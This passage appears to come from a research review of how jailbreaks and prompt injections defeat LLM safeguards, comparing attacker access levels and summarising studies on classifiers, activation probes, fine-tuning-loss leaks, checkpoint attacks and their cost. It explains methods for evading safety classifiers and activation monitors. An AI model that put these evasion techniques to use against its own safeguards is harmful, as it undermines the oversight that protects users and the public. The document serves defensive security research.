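The researchers chose the twelve defenses to cover a range of techniques, so they aren't a random sample. Even in a random sample, twelve failures out of twelve would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 22% of all defenses surviving, because 0.78^12 is about 5%. The sample also excludes the planning systems, which would have withstood most of the attacks. For each defense, the researchers picked the attack they expected to work best. That is right for finding weaknesses, but the resulting success rates don't measure how often a typical attacker would succeed.

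The benchmarks differ too. The authors followed the original papers' procedures where they could, and say that their figures don't rank the defenses. The 100% for Circuit Breakers and the 71% for PIGuard measure different goals on different models. IHO's 62% against Circuit Breakers isn't directly comparable with the 100% either, because it comes from different requests, a stricter threshold and a fixed budget.

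The objection that the attacks had an unlimited budget is weaker in practice than in theory. The authors reply that security can rest on computation only if an attack requires an amount that is out of reach, as in cryptography, and that a day on a cluster of processors isn't. Whether smaller amounts should count in a defense's favor is a separate dispute, but it hardly affects the search results, because the median successful search on Gemini needed between 14 and 46 queries against the six defenses in the AgentDojo table.

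The stronger reason to generalize is that in all twelve defenses, a model reads the attacker's text and its response determines what happens next, whether that model is the assistant or a detector. An attacker who can observe the response can search for text that produces the one they want. Better training can make this search longer, as it did for Meta-SecAlign, and *AttriGuard* and *CoER* may have made it much longer. Planning systems keep the model's response to the attacker's text from determining actions, so the same search cannot change them. This separation is not possible for most jailbreaks, because the user's text is the request that the model has to answer.

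## How much each kind of access helps an attacker

Attackers who know more about a system don't always succeed more often, because some attackers with only limited feedback have learned to get more out of it, and attack programs that use the model's weights often search badly.

### Final text only

When a chatbot refuses every version of a request, an attacker can't tell from its replies which version came closest to working. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, got a finer signal by asking the target model which of two inputs came closer to the attacker's goal. These comparisons were more reliable than ratings from 1 to 100, which didn't work because the open model they checked nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95. In comparisons, the model rarely picked the worse input unless the two were almost equal. It often failed to detect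 real improvements, but that only slows the search.

They used the method for jailbreaks, prompt injections and images. In one test, they altered 57 photographs slightly to make a model deny seeing what each showed. The table compares their method with a transfer attack, which prepares the image on other models, and with a combination of the two, which starts from the transferred image.

| Model | Comparisons only | Transfer only | Both |
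|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% |

On Claude Opus 4, the comparisons added 33 points to the transfer attack's success rate. On GPT-4o mini, they added only two because the transfer attack already worked so well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they compare inputs more accurately. Success rose with size across three Qwen models, from 5% to 21% to 47%. But Claude Opus 4 was harder to attack than the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, so capability can't be the only factor.

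An attacker can succeed even when each query returns only one bit of information. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) attacked the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against biological misuse in November 2025. Each query revealed only whether the classifier had flagged it. An automated search still found text that got past both classifiers, even on harmful questions not used in the search. It took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifier and 800,000 against OpenAI's. The search targeted only the classifiers, and the attack used a human-written jailbreak to get past the models' own refusals.

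A search that long triggers many flags, and a provider would normally ban the account. Davies and colleagues used accounts that were exempt from bans. If a provider flagged half of the 660,000 queries and banned each account after 100 flags, an attacker would use up 3,300 accounts. Davies and colleagues recommend that providers look for patterns across many queries, because their attack is hard to stop by judging each exchange separately. These defenses are much less effective against attacks that need few queries, such as the search that Nasr and colleagues ran on Gemini, which typically succeeded within 50 queries.

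### Scores, and which layer refused

Token probabilities let an attacker detect small improvements long before the model complies. Suppose one prompt has a 0.1% chance of getting a compliant reply and another has a 0.2% chance. An attacker who sees probabilities can measure their losses, 6.9 and 6.2, with one query to each prompt, while an attacker who sees only replies would need about 23,000 per prompt for an 80% chance of telling them apart at the 5% significance level.

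Providers have therefore cut back on the probabilities they return. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few services still returned the probability of every token, OpenAI returned only the 20 most likely, and others returned none. A list of 20 doesn't help an attacker whose preferred token ranks 500th, but it becomes useful once the attack has nearly worked.

Detectors can also leak scores. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the confidence scores of the injection detectors it attacked, but they didn't repeat the attack without those scores, so it's unclear how much they helped.

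Some systems also reveal which of their layers blocked a request. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline in which one classifier checks the user's prompt, the open model Qwen3-14B answers it, and another classifier checks the answer. They set the classifiers strictly enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is more than most products could accept. An ordinary attack that rewords requests persuasively never succeeded on their set of unambiguously harmful requests. The STACK attack succeeded on 71% of them. It works on one layer at a time, using information about which layer blocked a request, and then combines the results.

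The ordinary attack could have used the same information but didn't, so the difference between 0% and 71% reflects a better attack as well as better access. The 71% is also the result for the best of four finished attacks. McKenzie and colleagues report that the interface of Claude Opus 4 disclosed which layer had blocked a query, and that an attacker could infer this for GPT-5. They advise developers to make all refusals look alike. A system should also run every layer even after one has refused, so that a quick reply doesn't reveal an early block.

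### Practicing on a similar model

A transfer attack needs hardly any feedback from the target, since the attacker searches on a substitute and sends the target only the finished prompts. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues developed their attack with full access to a second pipeline, which used different classifiers, and then tried it on the original one. It succeeded on 33% of the requests, using 40 rewordings of each. A provider would find so few queries much harder to notice than a long search.

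The 33% slightly overstates how well an attacker who can't see the individual layers would do. To save time, the researchers chose their best candidates by testing them on the target's separate classifiers. An attacker who could query only the whole pipeline would have to test combinations of candidates, which takes more attempts.

The substitute has to resemble the target. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) found a suffix on a Llama 3 model retrained with SecAlign, then tried it on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a Llama 3.1 model retrained with a newer version of SecAlign. The suffix made the target print the attacker's word 63.9% of the time. Suffixes found on Mistral and Qwen models retrained in the same way never worked. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to release close relatives of their classifiers, and to train the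 classifiers on private data so that they differ from anything an attacker can download.

Closed models seem to resist transferred attacks better than open ones. *OET* (Pan, Liu and Xiao, 2025) tested strings optimized with GCG on eight sets of questions, with five tries per question. GPT-4o mini printed the attacker's phrase for at most 10% of the questions in any set and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for at most 29%, compared with 93% to 99% for the open model Qwen2 7B. The closed models were also trained differently, so we can't tell from this comparison whether hiding their weights made them more resistant.

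### The loss from a fine-tuning service

Many providers let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples. The service reports the training loss, which indicates how improbable the model found the answer in each example. Labunets and colleagues realized that an attacker could submit a prompt injection as the example and the attacker's desired output as the answer. If the training changes the model only negligibly, the loss describes the original model. They worked out that Google's service reported approximately

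loss = K(x) − log p(y | x),

where x is the prompt, y is the desired output and K(x) depends only on the prompt. The second term is the L_adv of a white-box attacker. K(x) adds noise, because it changes whenever the attacker edits the prompt, but it matters less for longer outputs.

The attack was tested on 40 hand-written injections, with optimized text added around each one. The control ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses.

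| Model | Original injections | Search with random numbers | Search with the real loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |

This control isolates the value of the loss signal better than most experiments on access do. The loss accounted for about 21 points on each model. Making random changes and keeping the version that worked best, which needs only black-box access, accounted for another 16 to 19 points.

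The advantage of using the real loss didn't always carry over to other models. Injections developed on Gemini 1.0 Pro with the real loss succeeded 86.5% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 82.5% for those developed with random numbers, a difference within the margin of error. Labunets and colleagues suspect that the newer model was better at following instructions, including injected ones.

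Google had tested Gemini 1.5 Flash with internal access and 15 million queries, and its attacks succeeded 0% to 9% of the time. But Google was looking for a single string that would extract sensitive information in many situations, while Labunets and colleagues optimized new text for every injection. An attacker with less access but an easier goal can succeed much more often.

Account limits would have been a weak defense against this attack. It took 90 fine-tuning requests per injection, each covering many candidate prompts, and the requests looked like ordinary customer jobs. The researchers never reached a rate limit, and they note that an attacker could also spread the work over several trial accounts. Google instead restricted the service in April 2025. It ruled out the very small training steps and began to report losses only for groups of at least four examples, so attackers could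 no longer match a loss to a prompt. These restrictions also give honest developers less control over their training, so Labunets and colleagues expect the problem to persist in some form.

### Knowing the defense's design

Tests of MELON give the most direct measurement of how much an attacker gains from knowing a defense's design. MELON reruns an assistant with a dummy request to summarize. Nasr and colleagues first ran their search against it on Llama 3.3 70B without telling the attacking model how the defense worked. The search succeeded 76% of the time because it found, by chance, injections that triggered the attacker's action only in the real run. When the attacking model had the paper and the implementation, it quickly learned to write injections that behaved differently during a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%.

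Knowing the design therefore added 19 points to the attacker's success rate, cutting failures from 24% to 5%. But MELON was already weak, since it let through about three quarters of attacks while its design was secret. Its developers could vary the dummy request between runs, which would force an attacker to find injections that can detect many different requests. Nasr and colleagues tested only the published version.

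Defensive prompts can leak too, and Hong and colleagues warn that a leaked prompt allows persistent jailbreaks. The leak may matter less if the attacker can query the live system, because the replies depend on the hidden prompt. An attacker who keeps the attack prompts that work is optimizing against the hidden prompt without having read it.

A leaked prompt is most useful to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. The attacker can attach it to an open model, search there without triggering flags, and send the provider only the finished prompts. In Mo and colleagues' tests, taking the defensive prefix into account raised PAIR's success rate from 1% to 21%. PAIR reads only the model's replies, so it could probably have achieved much of this gain without the leak by querying the live system.

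### The weights

Gradients have given attackers only a modest and uneven advantage in practice, though they should give a large one. Hong and colleagues ran 16 black-box attacks and four white-box attacks on the same five open models. The table shows the average success rates, followed by those of the strongest attack of each kind.

| Model | Average, black-box | Average, white-box | Strongest, black-box | Strongest, white-box |
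|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 55.0% | 90% | 98% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.8% | 48.3% | 71% | 81% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 46.4% | 47.0% | 85% | 96% |
| Phi-4 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 80% | 81% |
| Qwen3 8B | 44.0% | 30.7% | 97% | 78% |

Across the five models, white-box attacks had an average success rate of 42.3%, and black-box attacks 36.8%. Even this difference may have little to do with access to the weights. Many of the black-box attacks disguise a request as computer code or a picture made of letters, and small models often fail to understand the disguised version, so a model that would have answered the plain request gives a harmless answer instead. If we count only cases where an attack turned a safe answer into a harmful one, the rates are 22.5% and 21.2%. The white-box attacks also made far more calls per request.

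Hong and colleagues also used the 16 black-box attacks to compare these five models, which they ran themselves, with six they reached only through an API. (Five of the six are closed, while DeepSeek-V3 has public weights.) Attacks on the API models succeeded 26.5% of the time, about ten points less often than on the other five. But the API models had also complied with fewer of the plain requests, 10.3% compared with 36.0%. The attacks produced newly harmful answers at almost the same rate in both groups, 20.4% and 21.2%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

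They warn against attributing the remaining differences to access, because the API models also differ in size, safety training and how their providers serve them. The comparison measures how well two groups of models resist attacks that don't use the weights, so it can't show what would happen if someone stole the weights of a closed model.

### Filters and paraphrasing in 2023

Three years earlier, white-box access had seemed even less useful against some simple defenses. Jain and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of n tokens,

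log perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens).

GCG suffixes are mostly gibberish, so they have very high perplexity. The filter blocked any prompt with a higher perplexity than every plain harmful request in a standard set. This caught practically all GCG prompts on five models. A stricter version checked the text ten tokens at a time.

When Jain and colleagues added perplexity to the attacker's loss, almost all the new prompts got past the simple filter, but only 20% got past the stricter one. Optimizing harder for fluency made the suffixes useless as jailbreaks. GCG couldn't satisfy both goals at once, whereas attackers on image classifiers usually can. The stricter filter also flagged 9% of harmless prompts on average, and 15% with Vicuna. Jain and colleagues considered that too many to reject, and suggested passing suspicious prompts to other defenses.

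They also had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the model received it. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for requests without a suffix. On Guanaco, it fell from 96% to 33%, close to the rate without a suffix. Paraphrasing barely helped Alpaca, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack. Paraphrasing also made answers to ordinary requests 10% to 15% worse.

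The paraphraser could also be attacked. Jain and colleagues replaced ChatGPT with Llama 2 7B Chat, whose weights they had, and used GCG to find a text that it "paraphrased" into a ten-token adversarial string of their choice. An attacker could use such a text to get a working suffix through to the protected model. The researchers expected this to be much harder against a paraphraser with secret weights, but left that for others to test.

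Both defenses depended on the fragility of GCG's gibberish. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) still reported that the most effective attacks tended to be much less fluent than real text. But the successful prompts that language models wrote for Nasr and colleagues in 2025 looked like company policies, routine notes or requests for help with a novel. A perplexity filter is unlikely to flag such text, and a faithful paraphrase keeps the false pretext that makes the attack work. By then, Zhan and colleagues had also adapted gradient attacks to both defenses and succeeded more than half the time against small assistants.

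### Checkpoints from training

A model can still have dangerous inputs when GCG fails to find them. Yang and colleagues, whose paper was earlier titled *Alignment Under Pressure*, showed this with checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training. Retraining with StruQ or SecAlign gradually makes a vulnerable model more resistant. The researchers attacked an early checkpoint, used the resulting suffix to start an attack on the next, and continued until they reached the finished model.

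On Llama 3 8B with SecAlign, ordinary GCG made the finished model print "Hacked" in 6% of 50 examples. Using checkpoints, Yang and colleagues reached success rates of up to 96% on models with SecAlign and 100% on models with StruQ. Giving ordinary GCG the same total number of steps barely helped. In a harder test on Llama 3, they looked for one suffix to work on many prompts. Their suffix succeeded on 75.3% of 198 new prompts, while the one from ordinary GCG failed on all of them.

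Getting a model to print a fixed word is easier than stealing data through an assistant. The checkpoint attack also beat ordinary GCG on 20 examples with more varied instructions, succeeding 80% of the time compared with 15%, so its advantage doesn't depend on that one word.

Outsiders rarely have a developer's checkpoints, but they may not need them. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the original model and θ₁ for those of the retrained one, an attacker who has both can calculate substitutes:

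θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθ₁, for values of t between 0 and 1.

Yang and colleagues attacked 51 such mixtures in order and succeeded on 18 of 20 examples. Publishing a retrained version of an open model therefore gives attackers nearly everything the checkpoints would have.

All these tests used the same final weights, so the same suffixes could work against the model in each one. The extra access only gave GCG a better starting point.

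### Which access should count

Jain and colleagues called white-box robustness an aspiration and put gray-box attackers first. This was mainly a claim about deployment, where companies can keep their filters secret. They give Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID as examples of systems that owe much of their security to secret parameters. A defense that makes the search difficult for outsiders could be valuable even if an insider could break it.

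Nasr and colleagues want tests to assume that the attacker knows the defense's design. Otherwise, when a test fails to break a defense, the defense may be strong or the attacker may have known too little. Telling the attacker everything rules out the second explanation. They don't claim that every real attacker will have read the relevant paper, and they accept that the detectors they broke can still stop unsophisticated attackers.

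A company can follow both recommendations by hiding its filters from the public and giving the details to its testers. The disagreement is over whether a developer may count secrecy as part of a defense's measured strength. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that many improvised defenses relied on "security through obscurity" and proved ineffective. Measurements that count secrecy can be very unreliable. MELON, for example, lost most of its remaining resistance once the attacker read its paper. Similarly, OpenAI's interface didn't name which of GPT-5's layers had refused, but outsiders could work it out, so a test based on the assumption that they couldn't would have overstated the defense's strength.

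White-box tests have the opposite problem, because they can prove that a dangerous input exists without showing that an outsider would find it. Yang and colleagues' suffixes from Mistral and Qwen did not work against Meta-SecAlign-8B, so an attacker who had only those models could not have used this attack against it. To estimate the risk to a real product, a developer also needs tests that give the attacker realistic access and a realistic number of queries.

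Jain and colleagues also based their case for gray-box defenses on the weakness of text optimizers in 2023, which they said might change rapidly. Attacks have since grown stronger, but mostly through methods that don't use gradients. Since the strongest attacks now work from replies and perhaps a few scores, hiding the weights protects a model less than it used to. Providers can gain more by limiting feedback, for example by withholding detector scores and banning accounts that trigger many flags.

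## What defenders gain from seeing inside the model

A provider that keeps a model's weights secret can read the model's activations while it runs, but outsiders can't. Companies now use the activations to look for misuse. It isn't clear that this advantage will last, because attackers can change the activations by changing the prompt, even though they can't see them.

A disguised request is useless to the attacker unless the model can decode it. A small text classifier may be unable to decode a request written in cipher, for example, but the model has to work out the meaning to answer, and that meaning should then show up somewhere in its activations.

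### Probes and the refusal direction

A hidden state is the list of activations at one layer for one token. It has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B. A linear probe is a small classifier that computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The developer learns w and b from labeled examples, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The model has to produce h anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

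Researchers find the refusal direction by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. *Revisiting JBShield* cites experiments on 13 open chat models in which adding this direction to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with harmless prompts averaging (1, 1) and harmful ones (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. To project a hidden state onto this direction, the provider adds 0.6 times the first number to 0.8 times the second. The two averages project to 1.4 and 6.4, so a sensible threshold is 3.9, halfway between them. A new prompt at (3, 4) projects to 5.0, so the provider blocks it. A prompt at (7, −1) projects to 3.4 and passes, although it is far from the average harmless prompt. Movement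 at right angles to the direction doesn't change the projection, and in a hidden state with 4,096 numbers, an attacker has 4,095 independent ways to make such a movement.

### How an informed attacker beat JBShield

JBShield, a jailbreak detector from 2025, projects the hidden state of a prompt's last token onto two directions. The "toxic" direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The "jailbreak" direction separates jailbreaks of a particular type from the same requests in plain form. For each direction, JBShield uses the layer where the two groups differ most. It flags a prompt if both scores exceed their thresholds. A plain harmful request should trigger only the toxic signal, so JBShield doesn't flag it and relies on the model's own training to handle it.

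Reading activations at only a single token is risky even without an attacker. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary typos cause a large change in the activations at the misspelled token, and that this change fades quickly over the following tokens.

JBShield's developers reported a 0% attack success rate (ASR) for GCG attacks modified to change both scores. *Revisiting JBShield* tested the defense again on Llama 3 8B with 100 harmful requests. The attacker knew the model's weights and activations, as well as JBShield's directions, thresholds and calibration data. The attack could only add a suffix to each request, with up to 600 rounds of search. The table shows three versions of the attack.

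| What the search tried to lower | Suffixes found | Toxic signal fired | Jailbreak signal fired | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 98 | 93% | 100% | 6 |
| Toxic score | 94 | 0% | 100% | 47 |
| Both | 88 | 0% | 100% | 47 |

JBShield caught 98% of ordinary GCG prompts but almost none of the suffixes from the combined attack. *Revisiting JBShield* reports that 47 of that attack's 88 suffixes succeeded (53.4%). Out of 100 requests, the success rate is 47%, the same as for the simpler attack on the toxic score. A second part of JBShield, which adjusts the activations of suspicious prompts, reduced the 47 successes to 27.

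The jailbreak signal still fired for every suffix. If JBShield had needed only one signal to raise an alarm, it would have caught them all, though probably with more false alarms. But the search stopped as soon as JBShield no longer flagged the prompt, so the results don't show how hard it would be to suppress both signals.

### Checking several layers at once

The same researchers then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), after noticing that harmless and harmful prompts stay on opposite sides of the refusal direction as they pass through the model. The attack's prompts were near the middle at layer 18, where the search had acted on them, but drifted towards the harmful side by layer 32.

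RTV therefore measures how closely the hidden states align with the refusal direction at three layers and for each of the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers, written f(x) for a prompt x. RTV compares them with a group of known prompts using the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)],

where μ is the group's average and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If they vary independently, the formula divides each difference by its standard deviation and then takes the ordinary distance. In the two-number example, suppose harmless prompts have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The prompt at (7, −1) differs from their average by 6 and −2, which is 3 and 4 standard deviations, so its distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. That prompt passed the simple threshold, but a distance of 5 makes it an obvious outlier.

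RTV calculates a prompt's distance from a harmless group and a harmful group, and flags the prompt if it is far from both. With the cutoff set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught all 164 suffixes from the earlier attacks. With the cutoff set to flag 1%, it caught 81% of them.

The researchers also attacked RTV with full knowledge of its averages, covariances and cutoff. The better of two new attacks succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and took 13 times as many rounds of search as the attack on JBShield. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between suppressing refusal and looking harmless. But harmless prompts don't trigger refusals either, so it isn't clear why the two aims should conflict.

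The formula for the new attacks also seems to have a mistake. One term is meant to pull the prompt towards the harmless group, but it gets smaller as the distance grows, so minimizing it would push the prompt away and make it easier to detect. The smallest of the five weights tried for this term worked best, as one would expect if the term was hurting the attack. The mistake may only be a misprint, but if the program used the same formula, the 7% is very weak evidence for RTV.

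RTV also missed 42% of prompts from PAIR, which doesn't use activations. Some of those prompts may not have produced harmful answers, but a 42% miss rate is poor against an attack that wasn't designed to evade RTV.

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that optimized inputs can fool many kinds of activation monitor. Results from later white-box tests range from near-total evasion of one detector, in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), to a fall in detection from 94% to 73% for *BASIS* (2026).

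### Anthropic's text classifiers

All of these attackers had the weights, which people who attack a commercial chatbot normally lack. Anthropic's safeguards have had the most testing against attackers without the weights, and the first version didn't use activations. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content and had a language model generate training examples from them. They trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers as the model writes them. They aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all dangerous questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

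Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a contest in which 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests. An improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. In a public trial in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system, and one found a universal jailbreak.

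### Adding a probe

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its prompt. This helps when the prompt sets up a code, such as calling a dangerous chemical a food flavoring. To save money, they then had a small classifier screen all traffic and pass suspicious conversations to a larger one.

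In the final version, a linear probe screens conversations. It reads every layer of the protected model and averages its scores over neighboring tokens, so a single odd token can't stop an answer. When the probe's score is high, a text classifier also examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. During a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the classifier.

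The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Compute is relative to the first system.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals in production | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
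| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The probe's clearest benefit is that it needs little computation. The final system needs about an eighth of the computation of the two-stage text system, and Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-weight model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion weights.

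It is less certain that the probe made the system more secure. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on the final version over about 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the two-stage text system's rate, that many attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time, so the result could easily be chance. The two systems also protected different Claude models, and their tests used some different questions and rewards. Experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage text system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

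The probe doesn't explain the fall in refusals either. Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the first system's 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first system refused only 0.073% of requests, and both of the later text-only systems refused fewer requests than the system with the probe.

In a separate experiment, Cunningham and colleagues ran a probe on the model's activations and two text classifiers on about 7,000 saved red-teaming conversations, each set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the small text classifier and almost as well as the large one. Combining the probe with the large classifier worked best. The large classifier's scores were more similar to the small classifier's than to the probe's.

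The activations therefore seem to contain useful information that the text classifiers miss. Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output. That may be true for an attacker without the weights, but this experiment can't test it because it used static attacks from saved conversations.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes Davies and colleagues' search as probably the first automated attack to beat Anthropic's classifiers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues later used the same method at Anthropic for *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They got 92% to 100% of test prompts past the company's deployed classifier, but they don't specify what part the probe played.

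### Probes on Gemini

Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that now run in Gemini products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that long prompts were a particular problem. A simple probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a short harmful passage in a long prompt has little effect. For example, if 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and 9,900 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is −0.89 and the prompt looks safe.

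Their preferred probe takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which would be 10 in this example. The table compares both kinds of probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received each prompt with an instruction to classify it.

| Error | Averaging probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary request | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
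| Flags a legitimate security question | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses a short attack | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses an attack in a very long prompt | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses a known jailbreak | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses an attack rewritten as a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The windowed probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model and does better on long prompts and known jailbreaks. Using a probe first and sending only the doubtful cases to Flash gave slightly fewer errors overall than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

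The stories are more worrying, because the windowed probe missed 42.5% of them, about twice as many as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues call this test "adaptive red teaming", but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each story in a single attempt and still got this result without any feedback from the probe. If the activations always revealed what a disguised request was about, a probe should have had an advantage here. Perhaps the activations do contain that information, and the probe hadn't learned to find it because its training included no such stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

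### Separating the possible causes

A safeguard with a probe may survive testing because the attackers couldn't see the model's internals, because its classifier is better for some other reason, or because the attackers ran out of attempts. The results from Anthropic and Google don't separate these causes.

A better classifier can help a lot even if it doesn't use activations. When Cunningham and colleagues merged the separate prompt and answer classifiers, the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell by about half, although the counts were small. The probe also learned from labels produced by a text classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4, so some of its performance may come from that larger model.

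The 198,000 attempts on the final system are less than a third of the 660,000 queries that Davies and colleagues' search needed against Anthropic's classifiers, so the human testers may have stopped long before an automated search would have succeeded. The tests favored the attackers in other ways. During the 2025 public trial, an automatic grader showed participants how well they were doing, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged. In normal use, the company could investigate users who repeatedly triggered an alarm and update the classifiers.

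Feedback can make up for much of an attacker's missing access. Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, found that an attacking model that never saw the activations got past a probe on 8% of its first attempts and 64% of its later ones, after it had learned which attempts worked. Anthropic's design reveals less because a probe alarm only sends the conversation to the next stage, and the user sees the system's combined decision. The STACK attack showed that this kind of limited feedback is important.

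To measure how much hiding a model's internals from attackers helps defenders, researchers could put one probe on an open model and divide equally skilled attackers into two groups. One group would get the weights, the activations and the probe, and the other would see only the model's replies and refusals. Both would have the same questions and number of attempts, and the probe's threshold would stay fixed. The effect would be the difference between the two groups' success rates.

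But providers can hide the weights of a text classifier too. The researchers would therefore have to repeat the experiment with a text classifier that matched the probe's accuracy on static attacks and had the same false alarm rate. Suppose secrecy reduced the attack success rate from 60% to 20% with the probe, and from 60% to 30% with the text classifier. Reading the activations would then account for 10 points of the probe's 40-point reduction, and the other 30 would come from secrecy, which any provider can use.

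Running the experiment with 1,000, 100,000 and a million attempts per attacker would help show whether the advantage lasts. If the extra 10 points disappeared at the higher limits, the probe would only be slowing attackers down, and the provider would have to notice the search and stop it before it succeeded.

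## What the race costs each side

A safeguard that only slows attackers down can still be useful, because many will give up if finding a working prompt takes more effort than it is worth to them. In 2023, Jain and colleagues built this idea into their tests, proposing a limit on how many times the attacker may run the model. Image researchers instead limit how much an attacker may change a picture, but that makes little sense for prompts, which nobody inspects and which can be as long as the model can read.

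A standard GCG run takes 256,000 evaluations (500 steps with 512 candidates each). Jain and colleagues allowed 513,000 across two models, which equals a full run on each plus 1,000 evaluations, presumably for one gradient per step on each model. They estimated that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier, and argued that a defense has value if it greatly increases the computation an attacker needs.

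Nasr and colleagues reply that a day's work for a cluster of processors is not comparable to the computation that protects a cryptographic key. Guessing a 128-bit key takes up to 2^128 tries, while the 256,000 evaluations in a GCG run are only about 2^18. A cryptographer can also double the attacker's work by adding one bit to the key, which adds almost no work for legitimate users. Language-model defenses have no similar setting. The computation needed for an attack can also shrink. Jain and colleagues cited DiffPure as a defense that perhaps held only because attacking it took too much computation, and attackers have since found more efficient ways to compute its gradients.

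Renting 64 processors for a day costs about $3,000 at $2 an hour each. That might deter someone attacking for fun, but not a criminal gang that expects to steal more.

### When an attack pays for itself

A per-input defense adds to the cost of every request, including harmless ones, while an attacker pays for a search once and may reuse the result. Here is an example with invented figures:

- Answering a request costs 1 cent without the defense and 10 cents with it. (Some of the image defenses that Croce and colleagues timed were far slower than that.)
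- The service answers a million ordinary requests a day.
- The attacker searches on a private copy of the system and needs 256,000 evaluations to find a working prompt.
- Each use of the prompt is worth $100 to the attacker, who can use it ten times a day.

The attack breaks even after

R = Q × c × m / v

uses, where Q is the number of evaluations, c the cost of a request without the defense, m the factor by which the defense multiplies it, and v the value of each use. Without the defense, the search costs $2,560 and pays for itself after 26 uses. With the defense, it costs $25,600 and takes 256 uses.

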